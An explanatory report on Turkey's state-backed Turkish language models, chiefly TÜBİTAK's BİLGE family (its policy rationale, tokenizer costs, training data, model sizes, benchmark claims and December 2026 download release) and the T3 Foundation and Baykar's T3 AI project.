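# Turkish-language large language models backed by TÜBİTAK and the Turkish state

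## Why the Turkish state decided to fund its own language model

The Turkish government is funding its own large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, answer questions and translate. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, runs on an LLM. The Turkish project has produced BİLGE, a family of models that the public can download from noon on 11 December 2026, according to *Türk yapay zekası "BİLGE" 11 Aralık'ta halkın hizmetine sunulacak*, a report by the state news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

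TÜBİTAK, the Scientific and Technological Research Council of Türkiye, built BİLGE. It funds research in universities and companies and also runs its own institutes. Its centre for computing and information security, BİLGEM, includes the Artificial Intelligence Institute, which began work in 2021. TÜBİTAK BİLGEM's *Artificial Intelligence Institute*, the institute's description of itself, presents linking university research with industry as a large part of the institute's job. TÜBİTAK comes under the Ministry of Industry and Technology (Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı), whose minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, has been BİLGE's most visible political backer.

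The institute's director, Mehmet Haklıdır, defended the project at length on 3 February 2025 before an AI commission of the Turkish parliament (TBMM). The minutes record both his arguments and the deputies' doubts.

Haklıdır wanted a *base model*, trained only on general text, on which others could build specialised versions. TÜBİTAK Bilim Genç's *Türkçe Büyük Dil Modeli Projesi*, an explainer for young readers, describes the training material as billions of words from websites, books and articles. Developers then specialise the model through *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts for a particular use. Haklıdır compared the process to schooling, with TÜBİTAK taking the child through to the end of secondary school and specialisation following at university. His practical example was a bank that wants a chatbot. Banks could fine-tune one shared base model on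 financial data instead of each paying to train its own Turkish model from scratch.

### Why Turkish takes more tokens

A language model processes text as *tokens*, each of them a word or a piece of a word. The *tokenizer*, which splits the text, has a fixed list of these pieces. Its makers usually build the list by starting from single characters or bytes, finding the pair of neighbours that appears most often in a sample of text, adding that pair as a new piece, and repeating this many thousands of times. If the sample is mostly English, most of the pieces will be English, and a common word like "house" will be a single token.

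Turkish builds words by stacking suffixes. Take *evlerimizdekilerden*, which means "from the ones in our houses":

*ev* (house) + *ler* (plural) + *imiz* (our) + *de* (in) + *ki* (the one that is) + *ler* (plural) + *den* (from)

A tokenizer built for English is very unlikely to have this word, or even long stretches of it, on its list. It might cut the word into eight tokens, *ev|ler|im|iz|de|k|iler|den*, with two of the cuts in the wrong place for Turkish grammar. A tokenizer built on Turkish text, where these endings are very common, might need only three, *evlerimiz|deki|lerden*. Both splits are illustrations, since the exact cuts differ between tokenizers. The English phrase is six common words, so it takes about six tokens.

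Eight tokens is a third more than six, and companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, so the same content costs a third more in Turkish. A model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so a limit of 100,000 tokens holds only as much content in Turkish as 75,000 would in English. Answers come more slowly too, because the model writes one token at a time. Newer tokenizers with longer, more multilingual lists narrow the gap but don't close it. A model can still be good at Turkish with an inefficient tokenizer, but Haklıdır said the Turkish tokenizer still needed serious research.

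### From the 2021 strategy to the 2026 action plan

The government's first National AI Strategy appeared in the Official Gazette on 20 August 2021 (Mondaq, *The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024-2025 Action Plan*), about fifteen months before ChatGPT. It already contained an early form of one of the later arguments for funding a Turkish language model. The introduction to Government of Turkey's *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi 2021-2025* includes the aim of developing and running AI systems in keeping with "our common values". In the English edition, Government of Turkey's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021-2025* (2021), President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan writes of combining a technological breakthrough with the country's "deep-rooted civilization experience".

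The complaint became more specific after ChatGPT's release. *Büyük dil modellerinin Türkçe verisetleri ile eğitilmesi ve ince ayarlanması*, a June 2023 research paper, found that neither openly available models nor published datasets covered Turkish satisfactorily. It proposed building large Turkish datasets, training new models on them, and fine-tuning existing models with Turkish text, though only the second of these requires a new base model.

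Hasan Mandal, then TÜBİTAK's president, gave an early official statement of the idea at an AI summit in Istanbul. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish scientific board to back AI initiatives*, he said the model BİLGEM was building was strategically important and would let AI "think like a Turkish speaker", with Turkish culture and sensitivities as well as fluent grammar. The newspaper dates the speech to 17 April but gives no year. Orhan Aydın was running TÜBİTAK by February 2025, and the subject would make little sense before ChatGPT, so the year must be 2023 or 2024. 2024 seems more likely because the written commitment followed that summer.

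That commitment is in the 2024-2025 action plan, which AGORA's *National AI Strategy 2024-2025 Action Plan (Turkey)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, dates to 24 July 2024. Action 2.2 of Government of Turkey's *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi 2024-2025 Eylem Planı* makes the ministry and TÜBİTAK responsible for developing a Turkish LLM, and for setting up a community, volunteers included, to help build it. Several neighbouring actions show what officials had in mind:

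- a committee to set technical and ethical standards for domestic models, with the Turkish Language Association, the Turkish Historical Society and the state manuscript library among the bodies attached to it;
- a study of how much computing power the country needs, and an expansion of capacity;
- data from the Turkic republics, and use of the finished model there;
- exchanges of know-how with countries building their own models, and with global firms.

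The last item sits a little oddly beside the talk of independence, and it won't be the only case.

On 16 June 2025, the ministry opened a call to fund outside developers' projects that adapt Turkish models to particular sectors. Sırt (2025) reports in *Türkiye makes dual push with large language model, mapping initiatives* that each project could receive up to TL 50 million, then about $1.26 million, and that start-ups and technology developers in finance, health, education and energy could apply until 29 August. In Daily Sabah's *Ministry funds sector-specific projects to advance Turkish AI models*, Kacır says the funding is meant to "increase the representation power of Turkish in artificial intelligence" and strengthen the country's technological independence.

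Mehmet Mirat Satoğlu, who directs ULAKBİM, TÜBİTAK's computing and network centre, had told the parliamentary commission that 1,700 AI chips (GPUs) for a single project meant an investment of about $60 million. At that price, a full grant of TL 50 million buys about 36 GPUs. That may be enough to fine-tune a model, but it is not enough to train a competitive base model. The grants therefore fit the division of labour that Haklıdır described, except for the timing. Applications closed more than fifteen months before TÜBİTAK publicly released its own base model. Unless TÜBİTAK gave the winners private access to it, they had to start from somebody else's model.

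The current policy is the AI action plan that Erdoğan presented on 13 June 2026. Kacır introduced BİLGE the same day, as TRT Haber's *Türkiye'nin yerli ve milli yapay zeka modeli* reports. Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı's *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı* (2026) has 16 actions and covers much more than language. Its targets include 1 gigawatt of data centres, $10 billion of private investment, 10,000 advanced AI specialists, and base models for individual sectors, which the ministry wants on the market between 2028 and 2030. The state is to be the first customer for domestic AI products. The government has created two directorates to carry out the plan, one in the ministry and one under the Presidency, according to TURKSAM's *Türkiye Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*.

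One of the more concrete promises is 10 million GPU-hours a year for researchers, start-ups, small firms and public bodies. That equals only about 1,140 GPUs running continuously all year, shared across the whole country.

The ministry describes "digital sovereignty" as the principle behind these efforts, though the same passage still allows for foreign capital and foreign cloud companies. Kacır applies the principle to language in Haberler's *Yerli dil modeli 'BİLGE' kullanıma açılıyor* (2026), saying that models reflecting Turkish society's memory, values and language also matter for technological independence.

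### Could foreign companies cut Türkiye off?

Independence was also one of Haklıdır's main arguments in parliament. If a big technology company stopped Turkish start-ups and universities from using its technology, they could build on the national model instead.

There was reason for this worry in February 2025, because weeks earlier the outgoing Biden administration had published a rule limiting exports of AI chips. Ayyüce Türkeş Taş, a deputy for Adana, asked what the rule would mean for Türkiye. Fatih Sinan Esen, a TÜBİTAK specialist, cited DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had just made the share price of the chip designer Nvidia fall about 16 per cent in a day. He thought DeepSeek had shown that good models were possible with limited chips, so the restrictions might matter less than people feared.

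Utku Çakırözer, a deputy for Eskişehir, called that answer a defensive reflex. He said that if 17 or 18 countries can get chips freely and Türkiye can't, TÜBİTAK should tell parliament why, so that politicians can raise the matter with the United States, an ally. In his view, saying that China had overcome the ban helped nobody, particularly as he doubted how much anyone in the room would trust Chinese technology.

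Haklıdır replied that countries outside the trusted group could still buy 50,000 GPUs a year, or 100,000 if they met certain conditions, and that Türkiye would have no trouble buying up to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by 2027. He overstated the limit. The ceiling he quoted, 790 million units of "total processing performance", equals about 50,000 H100s and covered the whole period to 2027, not each year. The error made no practical difference, as Satoğlu put the price of 50,000 GPUs at $2.5 billion and admitted that Türkiye was some way from spending that much. The Trump administration then scrapped the rule in May 2025.

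The exchange shows that a national model is a poor defence against this threat, because it needs the same American-designed chips as any other model. BİLGEM has begun work on a domestic GPU, but Haklıdır said the first architectures were only just taking shape.

Having its own model protects Turkey if a company switches off its online service, but so does using a foreign model with *open weights*, meaning that its maker has published the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) for download. Nobody can take back a file that is already on a Turkish server. Haklıdır praised DeepSeek's openness and pointed out that the American restriction on exporting model weights applied only to closed models. The remaining danger is that companies stop publishing new open models. He mentioned that Meta had threatened to do this in Europe over the EU's AI law.

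He also warned, incorrectly, that Microsoft had bought 51 per cent of Mistral after the French company gathered French-language data with its government's support. Microsoft invested 15 million euros in Mistral in February 2024, which amounts to a small minority stake.

The withdrawal argument therefore holds, but in a weaker form than the one the deputies heard. The possibility that free base models will stop being available is a decent reason to have people in Türkiye who know how to train one, but a much less convincing reason to need a finished Turkish model now.

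Officials have since added a related argument about keeping data in Turkey. According to Haberler's *Yerli dil modeli BİLGE, Türkçe odaklı vitrine çıkıyor* (2026), BİLGE will allow national data to be stored and processed inside the country. Türkeş Taş, a deputy, also brought up reports of stolen e-government records and said that the more domestic the system, the better. But the benefit comes from running a model on your own machines, which any open-weight model allows.

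### How much Turkish is in a foreign model?

Haklıdır told the commission that Turkish made up 1.6 per cent of ChatGPT's training data and 2 per cent of the data for Google's Gemini. He attributed the first figure to leaks and the second to Google, but named no document for either. OpenAI does not publish the make-up of its current training data. It did so for GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of the model behind the first ChatGPT, and English accounted for about 93 per cent of the words. Since all other languages shared the remaining 7 per cent, a Turkish share of 1.6 per cent would be surprisingly high. The share in older models may therefore have been even lower than he said, which would strengthen his case.

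What a model learns about Turkish depends on how much Turkish text it is trained on, not on Turkish's share of the training data. TÜBİTAK had gathered close to 1 trillion tokens of Turkish, which Haklıdır described as nearly the language's entire footprint on the web, and about 300 billion remained after cleaning. Two per cent of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size Meta gave for its Llama 3 models in 2024, is also 300 billion. A small share of a very large corpus could therefore easily match TÜBİTAK's cleaned data, though the comparison is rough because different tokenizers count differently and Google hasn't disclosed the size of Gemini's corpus.

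If that trillion tokens is almost the whole Turkish web, foreign companies can collect it too. A national model can only outperform foreign ones through better cleaning, more weight on Turkish in training, or text that isn't on the open web. Haklıdır seems to have understood this. When Hasan Öztürk, a deputy for Bursa and a computer engineer, asked where the data came from, Haklıdır said that TÜBİTAK had started turning the Education Ministry's video lessons into text and was in talks with Anadolu Ajansı, the broadcaster TRT and the national library, with attention to copyright. Those archives are probably the best asset a state has in this field, because foreign companies can't get them by crawling the web.

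He also made a stronger claim, that foreign models don't know Turkish, only pretend to, and mostly talk to Turks through translation. Taken literally, this is incorrect, because an LLM has no separate translation step and uses the same parameters for every language. But a model trained on little Turkish text about a subject can draw on what it learned from English, so that the facts and examples in its Turkish answer come from elsewhere. That is a reasonable concern for Turkish law or local history, though it shrinks as models improve. GPT-4, developed without the Turkish state's help, was already much better than GPT-3.5 at telling apart the meanings of Turkish homonyms.

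### American answers, Turkish answers

The cultural argument got the warmest reception. Haklıdır said that ChatGPT answers global questions like an American about 90 per cent of the time, citing "an important publication" that he didn't name. He blamed training data from users of the American forum Reddit. He argued that a Turkish schoolchild who talks to ChatGPT every day would pick up American prejudices without noticing. His example was prejudice against Black people, which he said does not exist in Türkiye. He gave no evidence for that claim, and many people would dispute it.

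Reddit's part is smaller than he suggested. Most of the text in OpenAI's published data mix for GPT-3 came from a general crawl of the web, and OpenAI used Reddit mainly to select pages that Reddit users had linked to. But even without Reddit, a model trained mostly on English-language text will tend to reproduce the assumptions in that text.

The commission's chair, Fatih Dönmez, asked whether the bias came from the data or from the companies' values. He was thinking of questions about Israel and the Palestinians, which he believed chatbots answered differently depending on the user's country. Haklıdır said it came from both. He described a study of 17 widely used LLMs, all of which had an ideological slant. The slant came partly from the training text and partly from the rules that developers add afterwards to control a chatbot's answers. He said that Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba,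 gives the Chinese government's view when asked in Chinese and a milder one when asked in English.

Aydın thought a neutral model was nearly impossible because a model reflects whoever trained it, and he warned of "digital imperialism" if all models came from a single culture.

But if that's right, a Turkish model built by a state council with data from the state news agency and the state broadcaster will have a slant too, and the Qwen example shows what that can look like. Turks themselves disagree about what "Turkish values" are. The standards committee in the 2024 plan is one body that might define them, and the plan attaches universities and civil society groups to it alongside the state's cultural bodies. Sevilay Çelenk, a deputy for Diyarbakır, came closest to raising the problem when she asked what ethical safeguards existed against authoritarian governments misusing AI before elections.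 Aydın replied that people read the leaflet before they take a medicine, and that AI would likewise need rules. He pointed to the regulatory measures in the national strategy but named no safeguard for the language model.

The cultural argument works better as a case for variety. Having several models with different, known slants is healthier than having one, and a Turkish model would add to that variety if its builders disclosed what went into it. Haklıdır promised part of this by saying that TÜBİTAK would use data it had cleaned itself and whose contents it knew. It is unclear whether outsiders would also learn what the data contained.

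### The money

Çakırözer also asked how Türkiye can compete when it can't spend anything like the $500 billion the Americans had just announced for Stargate, a data-centre project.

Haklıdır answered that Turkey shouldn't try to compete, at least not with the top three. Designing a new model architecture is very expensive, he said, and the country would have to recover the money by selling the result. He thought it better to use open-source technology, contribute to it, and build smaller models on fewer GPUs. Satoğlu again brought up DeepSeek, which he said ran on 2,000 GPUs at a tenth of the usual cost, or about $250 million instead of $2.5 billion. Even the lower figure is far more than a TL 50 million grant. Haklıdır had said earlier in the session that he did not believe DeepSeek's reported cost of $6 million, but that may be consistent with Satoğlu's much higher figure.

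Building a modest model from open-source parts is a sensible answer on cost, though a much less ambitious one. Such a model won't replace ChatGPT for most people, but it can serve as the shared base in Haklıdır's banking example. If the base is good, this role seems to defend the project against the charge of imitation better than the talk of sovereignty does. A bank can fine-tune a foreign open-weight model instead, and it will if that model works better in Turkish. In TRT Haber's *Bakan Kacır*, Kacır makes the same pitch to start-ups, researchers and companies, encouraging them to build new products on Türkiye's own AI capabilities.

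Sharing a base model saves money only if there is just one, but state institutions are also partners in T3 AI, the model of the T3 Foundation and the drone maker Baykar. Daily Sabah lists Microsoft, the Education Ministry, Anadolu Ajansı and TRT among the project's partners. Haklıdır wanted material from the last three for TÜBİTAK's model.

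## BİLGE, the model family built by TÜBİTAK

### The training text

In February 2025, Haklıdır told parliament that TÜBİTAK had about 300 billion tokens of Turkish text left after cleaning. In December 2026, Anadolu Ajansı reported a raw pool of about 1 trillion Turkish words from books, newspapers, official documents and the internet.

The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the second counts words, and does so before cleaning. A Turkish word takes perhaps 1.5 to 2.5 tokens on average, depending on the tokenizer, so a trillion words would make 1.5 to 2.5 trillion tokens. Cleaning then removes most of them, including menus, advertisements, spam and a great many duplicates, from which a model gains very little. The news coverage of BİLGE contains duplicated text of this kind. Uzmanpara's *Türk yapay zekası BİLGE görücüye çıkıyor!* (2026) and *Yerli ve milli... Türk yapay zekası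 BİLGE göreve başlıyor!* (2026) appeared a day apart on different websites, with the same long sentence near the top of both.

In early 2025, TÜBİTAK had roughly 30 per cent of its collected data left after cleaning. At that rate, a trillion words would yield 450 to 750 billion tokens for training. But Haklıdır had also spoken of nearly a trillion *tokens* before cleaning, and words and tokens may have been confused before the figure reached the newspapers. If so, the pool has hardly grown since.

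For comparison, AdaMLLab's *TurMix*, which anyone can download, contains 168 billion tokens of filtered Turkish from five public datasets, with overlaps removed. Token counts vary by tokenizer, but TÜBİTAK's cleaned text of early 2025 seems to have been less than twice as large.

The larger of BİLGE's two base models has 9 billion parameters, so 300 billion tokens would give it about 33 tokens per parameter. This is only an illustration, since TÜBİTAK may have found more text by the time it trained the model, added other languages, or repeated the same text several times.

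In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between model size and training text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so a larger model must be trained on less text. They found that the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is the usual yardstick, and 33 tokens per parameter is well above it.

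The rule doesn't account for the computation needed to run the model after training, though. Training a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter takes a lot of computation for its size, but the model then takes little to run, and developers now make small models that way. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, which makes 33 very low by comparison.

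The same formula suggests that text was a tighter limit than chips. Training 9 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²² operations. An Nvidia H100 manages around 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so the run would need about 11,000 GPU-hours, or less than five days on 100 GPUs. Experiments and failed runs would add to this, but it is still a modest amount of computing.

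### Text written by machines

One way around a shortage of text is to have a language model write more of it. BİLGEM has published some of the results on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. The BILGEM AI page there lists four datasets, last updated in November 2025:

- BILGE-Synthetic-Web, 5.58 million rows;
- BILGE-Synthetic-Stories, 2.87 million rows;
- BILGE-Synthetic-Math, 1.3 million rows;
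- BILGE-Wiki-Tr-Plus, 619,000 rows.

Going by the dataset names, about 94 per cent of the rows are "synthetic", the usual label for machine-generated text. By September 2025, BİLGEM had posted what appear to be the same collections through another account, BİLGEM NLP, under names such as SomeTurkishData-web-v1. Three have the same row counts as before, while the Wiki set now has about 13,000 fewer rows. The new names are an improvement because the old ones didn't indicate where the text came from.

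Documents in TurMix average about 770 tokens. At that length, the ten million rows in all four datasets would hold about 8 billion tokens, less than 3 per cent of 300 billion. The datasets are therefore only a small part of BİLGE's training data, assuming that TÜBİTAK used them for BİLGE, as their names suggest.

Worked mathematics problems are much scarcer on the web in Turkish than in English, and a model can produce synthetic ones by the million. But text from an American or Chinese model carries over some of that model's habits and assumptions, even if the Turkish is perfect, and Haklıdır wanted a national model to avoid those.

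### Five models

The family that Anadolu Ajansı describes has five members.

| Model | Parameters | Reported as trained from scratch? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base model | 1 billion | Yes | Work on limited hardware |
| Larger base model | 9 billion | Yes | A base for assistants that answer from an organisation's own documents |
| Instruction model | 27 billion | Not stated | Carrying out users' requests |
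| Translation model | 27 billion | Not stated | Turkish to English and back |
| Embedding model | Not stated | Not stated | Searching documents by meaning |

A model's size largely determines who can run it. A parameter normally takes two bytes of memory, so the smallest model needs about 2 gigabytes, the 9-billion-parameter model 18, and each of the 27-billion-parameter models 54. Users can compress the parameters to about a quarter of that size with some loss of quality, which would let even the largest models run on a good gaming computer.

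A base model has only learned to continue text, so it doesn't reliably answer questions as a chatbot would. If someone types "What is the capital of Türkiye?", it may answer "Ankara" or add four more quiz questions. A company that wants an assistant has to fine-tune the model first on examples of requests and good replies. TÜBİTAK has already done this for the 27-billion-parameter instruction model, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants an assistant that works without further training.

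The embedding model turns text into a long list of numbers instead of generating new text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A hospital could convert all its clinical notes this way and store the lists. When a doctor searches for *kalp krizi* (heart attack), the software converts the query too and looks for the closest matches. These should include notes that a keyword search would miss because they only mention *miyokard enfarktüsü*, the medical term.

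Most of the suggested uses involve a document assistant that combines the two kinds of model. The embedding model finds the relevant passages, the software adds them to the request, and the instruction model (or a fine-tuned version of the 9-billion-parameter model) uses them to write an answer. This suits Turkish law rather well because the software can look up the current version of a law that has changed since the model was trained.

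### Where do the 27-billion models come from?

Anadolu's report describes only the two base models as trained from scratch. The headline of Özay (2026), *Sıfırdan eğitildi* ("trained from scratch"), applies the phrase to BİLGE as a whole. Neither account gives a starting point for the 27-billion-parameter models.

Developers often train an existing open model further on their own language, which costs a small fraction of training a new one from scratch. INSAIT, for example, built *BgGPT Gemma 3 27B IT*, a Bulgarian model of the same size, on Google's Gemma 3.

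TÜBİTAK may have done the same. Training a 27-billion model from scratch is harder than training a 9-billion one, so a team that had done it would have had good reason to advertise it. The June article *Yerli ve milli...* also gave the family's range as 1 billion to 122 billion parameters, although the December list has nothing above 27 billion. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series, from early 2026, includes open models with 27 billion and 122 billion parameters. Matching sizes are weak evidence, though, because Qwen3.5 also has a 9-billion model, and TÜBİTAK reportedly trained its own model of that size from scratch.

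BİLGE seems more likely than not to have started from a foreign model, and its release should quickly show whether it did. A model download normally includes a file that lists the number of layers, their width and the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary. If these match a known model, anyone can compare the two models' parameters, which usually stay fairly close after further training. The licence may reveal the original model even sooner, because open-model licences commonly require developers to pass on a notice of the original.

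Building on an open model would be a sensible use of public money and would fit the approach Haklıdır defended in parliament, but it would not fit the publicity. *Türkiye's Domestic AI Assistant "Bilge" to be Unveiled on June 13* (2026), an article on a site that promotes Turkish products, described the assistant as running on a "100 percent domestic language model", and *Yerli ve milli...* said that engineers developed BİLGE end to end with domestic means. An assistant has to follow instructions, and the only general-purpose model announced for December that is ready to do so is the 27-billion instruction model, so the "100 percent" claim may well refer to a model whose origin is unclear. Even the two base models will have been trained on foreign-designed chips, unless TÜBİTAK has undisclosed hardware.

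### The rice pudding test

TÜBİTAK's main published evidence of BİLGE's quality is a test of "cultural translation" from English into Turkish. BİLGE's website gives the example of "Rice Pudding", which BİLGE translated as *sütlaç*, the name of the Turkish dessert, while other models produced *Tatlı Pirinç* (sweet rice) and *Pirinçli Puding* (pudding with rice).

*Sütlaç* is clearly the right word for a Turkish menu, but most English-Turkish dictionaries also give it, so the example is better evidence that the rivals did badly than that BİLGE did something difficult. Translation is harder when the nearest Turkish equivalent would be wrong. In a novel about an English boarding school, for example, the children are eating a different dish, and calling it *sütlaç* would lose that difference. A good test of cultural translation should include both kinds of case.

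Sources disagree on the scale of the score. Haberler reported it in June as 44.44 out of 50, which would be 89 per cent, while Anadolu Ajansı reported it in December as about 44 out of 100, the best of four models. The figure fits either scale, because 44.44 is eight ninths of 50 and four ninths of 100.

The December version is probably right, because Anadolu attributes it to results that TÜBİTAK BİLGEM published, and common measures of translation quality run from 0 to 100. The "out of 50" may have come from a chart whose axis stopped at 50, though that is a guess. The conflict will remain unresolved until TÜBİTAK states the scale.

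Anadolu's report doesn't say which measure TÜBİTAK used, so the score of 44 out of 100 is hard to interpret. One standard measure, BLEU, counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. Good translators often choose different words, so even very good translations can score well below 50 on BLEU. But if the score is the share of phrases that BİLGE got right, it failed on more than half.

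It also doesn't name the three rivals, which matter at least as much. Beating three small open models would be a decent result for a 27-billion-parameter translation model, while beating the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be remarkable. The *sütlaç* alternatives suggest the rivals were weaker models, since a leading model of 2026 would be very unlikely to produce *Tatlı Pirinç*.

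The claim in *Yerli ve milli...* that BİLGE performs "up to" 41 per cent better than global rivals has the same problem. "Up to" means the figure comes from the most favourable comparison, and *Yerli ve milli...* names neither the task nor the rival. If the figure comes from the translation test, the rival would have scored about 31.5 points.

All of this evidence comes from the developer. Once the models are released, others can run them on independent test sets such as *TurkBench* (2026), which has 8,151 questions and tasks.

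### Thinking in Turkish, at half the cost

Anadolu also reports that BİLGE uses Turkish as its main language of thought. This could mean that its developers trained it to write its intermediate steps in Turkish, since many current models write out such steps before they answer. Turkish users can check these steps more easily, but writing them in Turkish doesn't guarantee better answers, particularly if most of the mathematics and science in the training data was in English.

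BİLGE can reportedly process Turkish at "almost half" the cost, faster and with less energy, but the report gives no baseline for comparison.

The most likely explanation is the tokenizer. The computation needed to process a text is roughly proportional to the model's parameter count times the number of tokens. If BİLGE's tokenizer splits a Turkish document into 1,000 tokens and a foreign one produces 2,000, a BİLGE model will need about half the computation of a foreign model of the same size. That saving is plausible compared with an older tokenizer built mainly for English, but less so compared with recent multilingual ones.

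A larger model can easily cancel out the savings from using fewer tokens. Suppose a foreign model with 9 billion parameters needs 2,000 tokens for a document and BİLGE's 27-billion-parameter model needs 1,000. Multiplying parameters in billions by thousands of tokens gives 18 for the foreign model and 27 for BİLGE, so BİLGE needs 50% more compute.

If the 27-billion models do start from a foreign model, they may also use its tokenizer. Developers often keep the original tokenizer because a model's parameters are trained on the pieces of text it produces, so replacing it means retraining at least part of the model. The saving might then apply only to the 1- and 9-billion models, and not to the 27-billion size that most people would want to use. On 11 December anybody can run the same page of Turkish through BİLGE's tokenizers and their competitors' and count the tokens.

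### From the June launch to the December download

Kacır introduced BİLGE on 13 June 2026 in a video on social media. CE Report's *Türkiye showcases homegrown AI assistant* describes him greeting the model and asking how it would describe itself. He had also invited it to join a panel at that day's AI summit in Istanbul.

People evidently wanted to try the model. Shortly before midnight that same day, Haberler's *TÜBİTAK, Türkçe dil modeli altyapısı "Bilge"nin henüz genel kullanıma açılmadığını bildirdi* (2026) reported TÜBİTAK's notice that it was not yet open for general use and that official channels would announce how to get access. Erdoğan had described it as still in development.

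The president was to get BİLGE before the public. Kacır said that it would from then on serve the state as his personal AI assistant, and promised programmes to speed up its adoption in different sectors. At the end of June, TRT Haber's *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan'ın yapay zeka asistanı "BİLGE" vitrine çıkıyor* reported that it still needed some final touches before public access. These took more than five months, and Euronews' *TÜBİTAK'ın Türkçe yapay zeka modeli Bilge için geri sayım* (2026) confirms 11 December as the release date.

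The release will be very different from the June demonstration. TÜBİTAK won't offer a chat service. Instead, visitors to bilge.gov.tr will choose a model from the open models section, accept the licence and terms of use, and download it for free. They will have to register, but won't have to name an employer or institution. They can then adapt the model to their needs. Because it runs on their own machines, TÜBİTAK won't receive their prompts, their documents or the model's answers.

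How open these models are depends on their licence. Anadolu's examples include banks, which suggests that TÜBİTAK allows commercial use. A start-up also needs to know whether it may publish a modified version and whether TÜBİTAK can change the terms later.

On its Hugging Face page, which had no models yet, TÜBİTAK BİLGEM says its job is to develop core technology, not applications for end users. It argues that maintaining an app would take resources away from the models, and that start-ups can build products for many more needs than one institute could. This is consistent with what Haklıdır told parliament, although the president's assistant is an unusual first use for an organisation that doesn't make applications.

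Offering the models as a download has other advantages. A free chatbot for millions of people would need a large number of GPUs running constantly, and TÜBİTAK would be held responsible for anything embarrassing it wrote. With a download, users supply the hardware and take on much of the responsibility. The drawback is that the public mentioned in Anadolu's headline won't get much on 11 December. People comfortable installing models can have one running that afternoon, but everyone else has to wait for a company or a public body to build something.

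Neither Anadolu's report nor the Hugging Face page mentions safety tests, rules for what the models should refuse to write, or a technical report. TÜBİTAK may publish these with the models. A technical report would normally cover the training data, each model's starting point and the test details, which would answer most of the open questions about BİLGE.

Safety information matters more for these models than for a chat service, because TÜBİTAK can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, whereas a chatbot's operator can correct dangerous advice the same day. The two base models probably have little or no training in refusing harmful requests, since developers usually add that during fine-tuning. Anadolu lists processing medical records and supporting clinical decisions among the uses. A hospital that wants to do this should know how often the model leaves a drug allergy out of a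 summary, and if TÜBİTAK has not measured that, the hospital will have to.

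## T3 AI, the model of the T3 Foundation and Baykar

T3 AI also has official backing, but the Turkish Technology Team Foundation (T3 Foundation) and a private company, Baykar, Turkey's leading drone maker, built it. Selçuk Bayraktar chairs the foundation's board of trustees and is Baykar's chief technology officer. He is also President Erdoğan's son-in-law, as Turkish Minute notes in *Turkish defense contractor, gov’t-backed foundation launch social media platform with integrated AI*.

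### A private project with public partners

Bayraktar led the group that set up the Foundation in 2016, in the Istanbul building where Baykar had begun its drone work. This account comes from KÜRE Ansiklopedi's *T3 Foundation*. Baykar's AI staff helped start that online encyclopedia, but nothing in the article seems controversial. The Foundation's best-known project is TEKNOFEST, an aviation and technology festival. T3 Foundation's *It Started with a Dream, Reached Millions* also lists technology workshops in all 81 provinces and Take Off, a summit for start-ups.

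Cemal Fatih Kuyucu, who heads Baykar's AI unit, told the parliamentary AI commission on 28 April 2025 that the company had more than 6,500 employees and paid for its work entirely from its own capital (Türkiye Büyük Millet Meclisi, *Ankara Çalışma Ziyareti Tutanakları*, 2025). Baykar is still close to the state, since the Turkish armed forces fly its drones and arms exports need official permission.

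The Foundation is close to the state too. It recruits volunteers under the slogan "National Technology Initiative", and the Industry Ministry has a directorate general named after National Technology. Daily Sabah's *Take Off Istanbul 2025 gears up to host global startup community* (2025) reported that an official from that directorate joined the organisers at a press briefing for the 2025 summit. Bayraktar also wrote a foreword for a book on AI from the Turkish Academy of Sciences, TÜBA (2026).

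T3 AI is legally private but depends partly on public institutions, which makes it harder to hold to account. Türkiye's freedom-of-information law covers public bodies, so citizens can request information from TÜBİTAK about BİLGE's training data. For T3 AI, they would have to ask the Education Ministry what it had supplied.

### From the summit to a one-day beta

Bayraktar announced the project in his closing speech at the Take Off summit in December 2023. Ganbay (2023), in *Turkiye started working on domestic artificial intelligence model*, quoted him on 8 December promising a project centred on Turkish and "completely open source, covering all languages". SavunmaTR's *T3 AI’LE Türkiye’nin Büyük Dil Modeli* adds that he compared current language models to parrots. Asked whether AI might wipe out humanity, he would answer that people had already developed, and even used, technologies that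 could.

On 24 February 2024 the Foundation named the project T3 AI'LE, a play on "AI" and *aile*, the Turkish word for family. "Family" referred to the volunteers the Foundation invited to help develop and test the model. The name later became T3 AI.

Kuyucu told the commission that more than 4,000 volunteers had taken part. Less than three months later, Anadolu Ajansı put the number at 1,792, from 67 provinces. The larger figure may include everyone who signed up and the smaller one only those who did some work, but neither source explains how it counted.

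It is also unclear what the volunteers did with the data. On projects like this, volunteers usually write questions with good answers, correct a model's replies, or choose the better of two replies. This work can do a lot to shape how a model answers, but volunteers can't write enough to teach it Turkish from scratch. If each of the 1,792 wrote 100 examples of 200 tokens, they would produce about 179,000 examples, a respectable set for fine-tuning, but only 36 million tokens. TÜBİTAK's cleaned text of early 2025 was more than 8,000 times larger.

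The public could first use T3 AI on 11 July 2025, on the TEKNOFEST social platform (now NSosyal), which the Foundation and Baykar had just launched. Users tagged T3 AI in a post to get an answer. It could reply in Turkish and other languages.

The beta ended the same day, according to the Anadolu report in Yeni Şafak's *Turkish large language model T3 AI launches beta version* (2025). A farewell post on the model's account said it would return "renewed and a lot stronger very soon". The developers said they had collected data and feedback, but the coverage contains none of the results.

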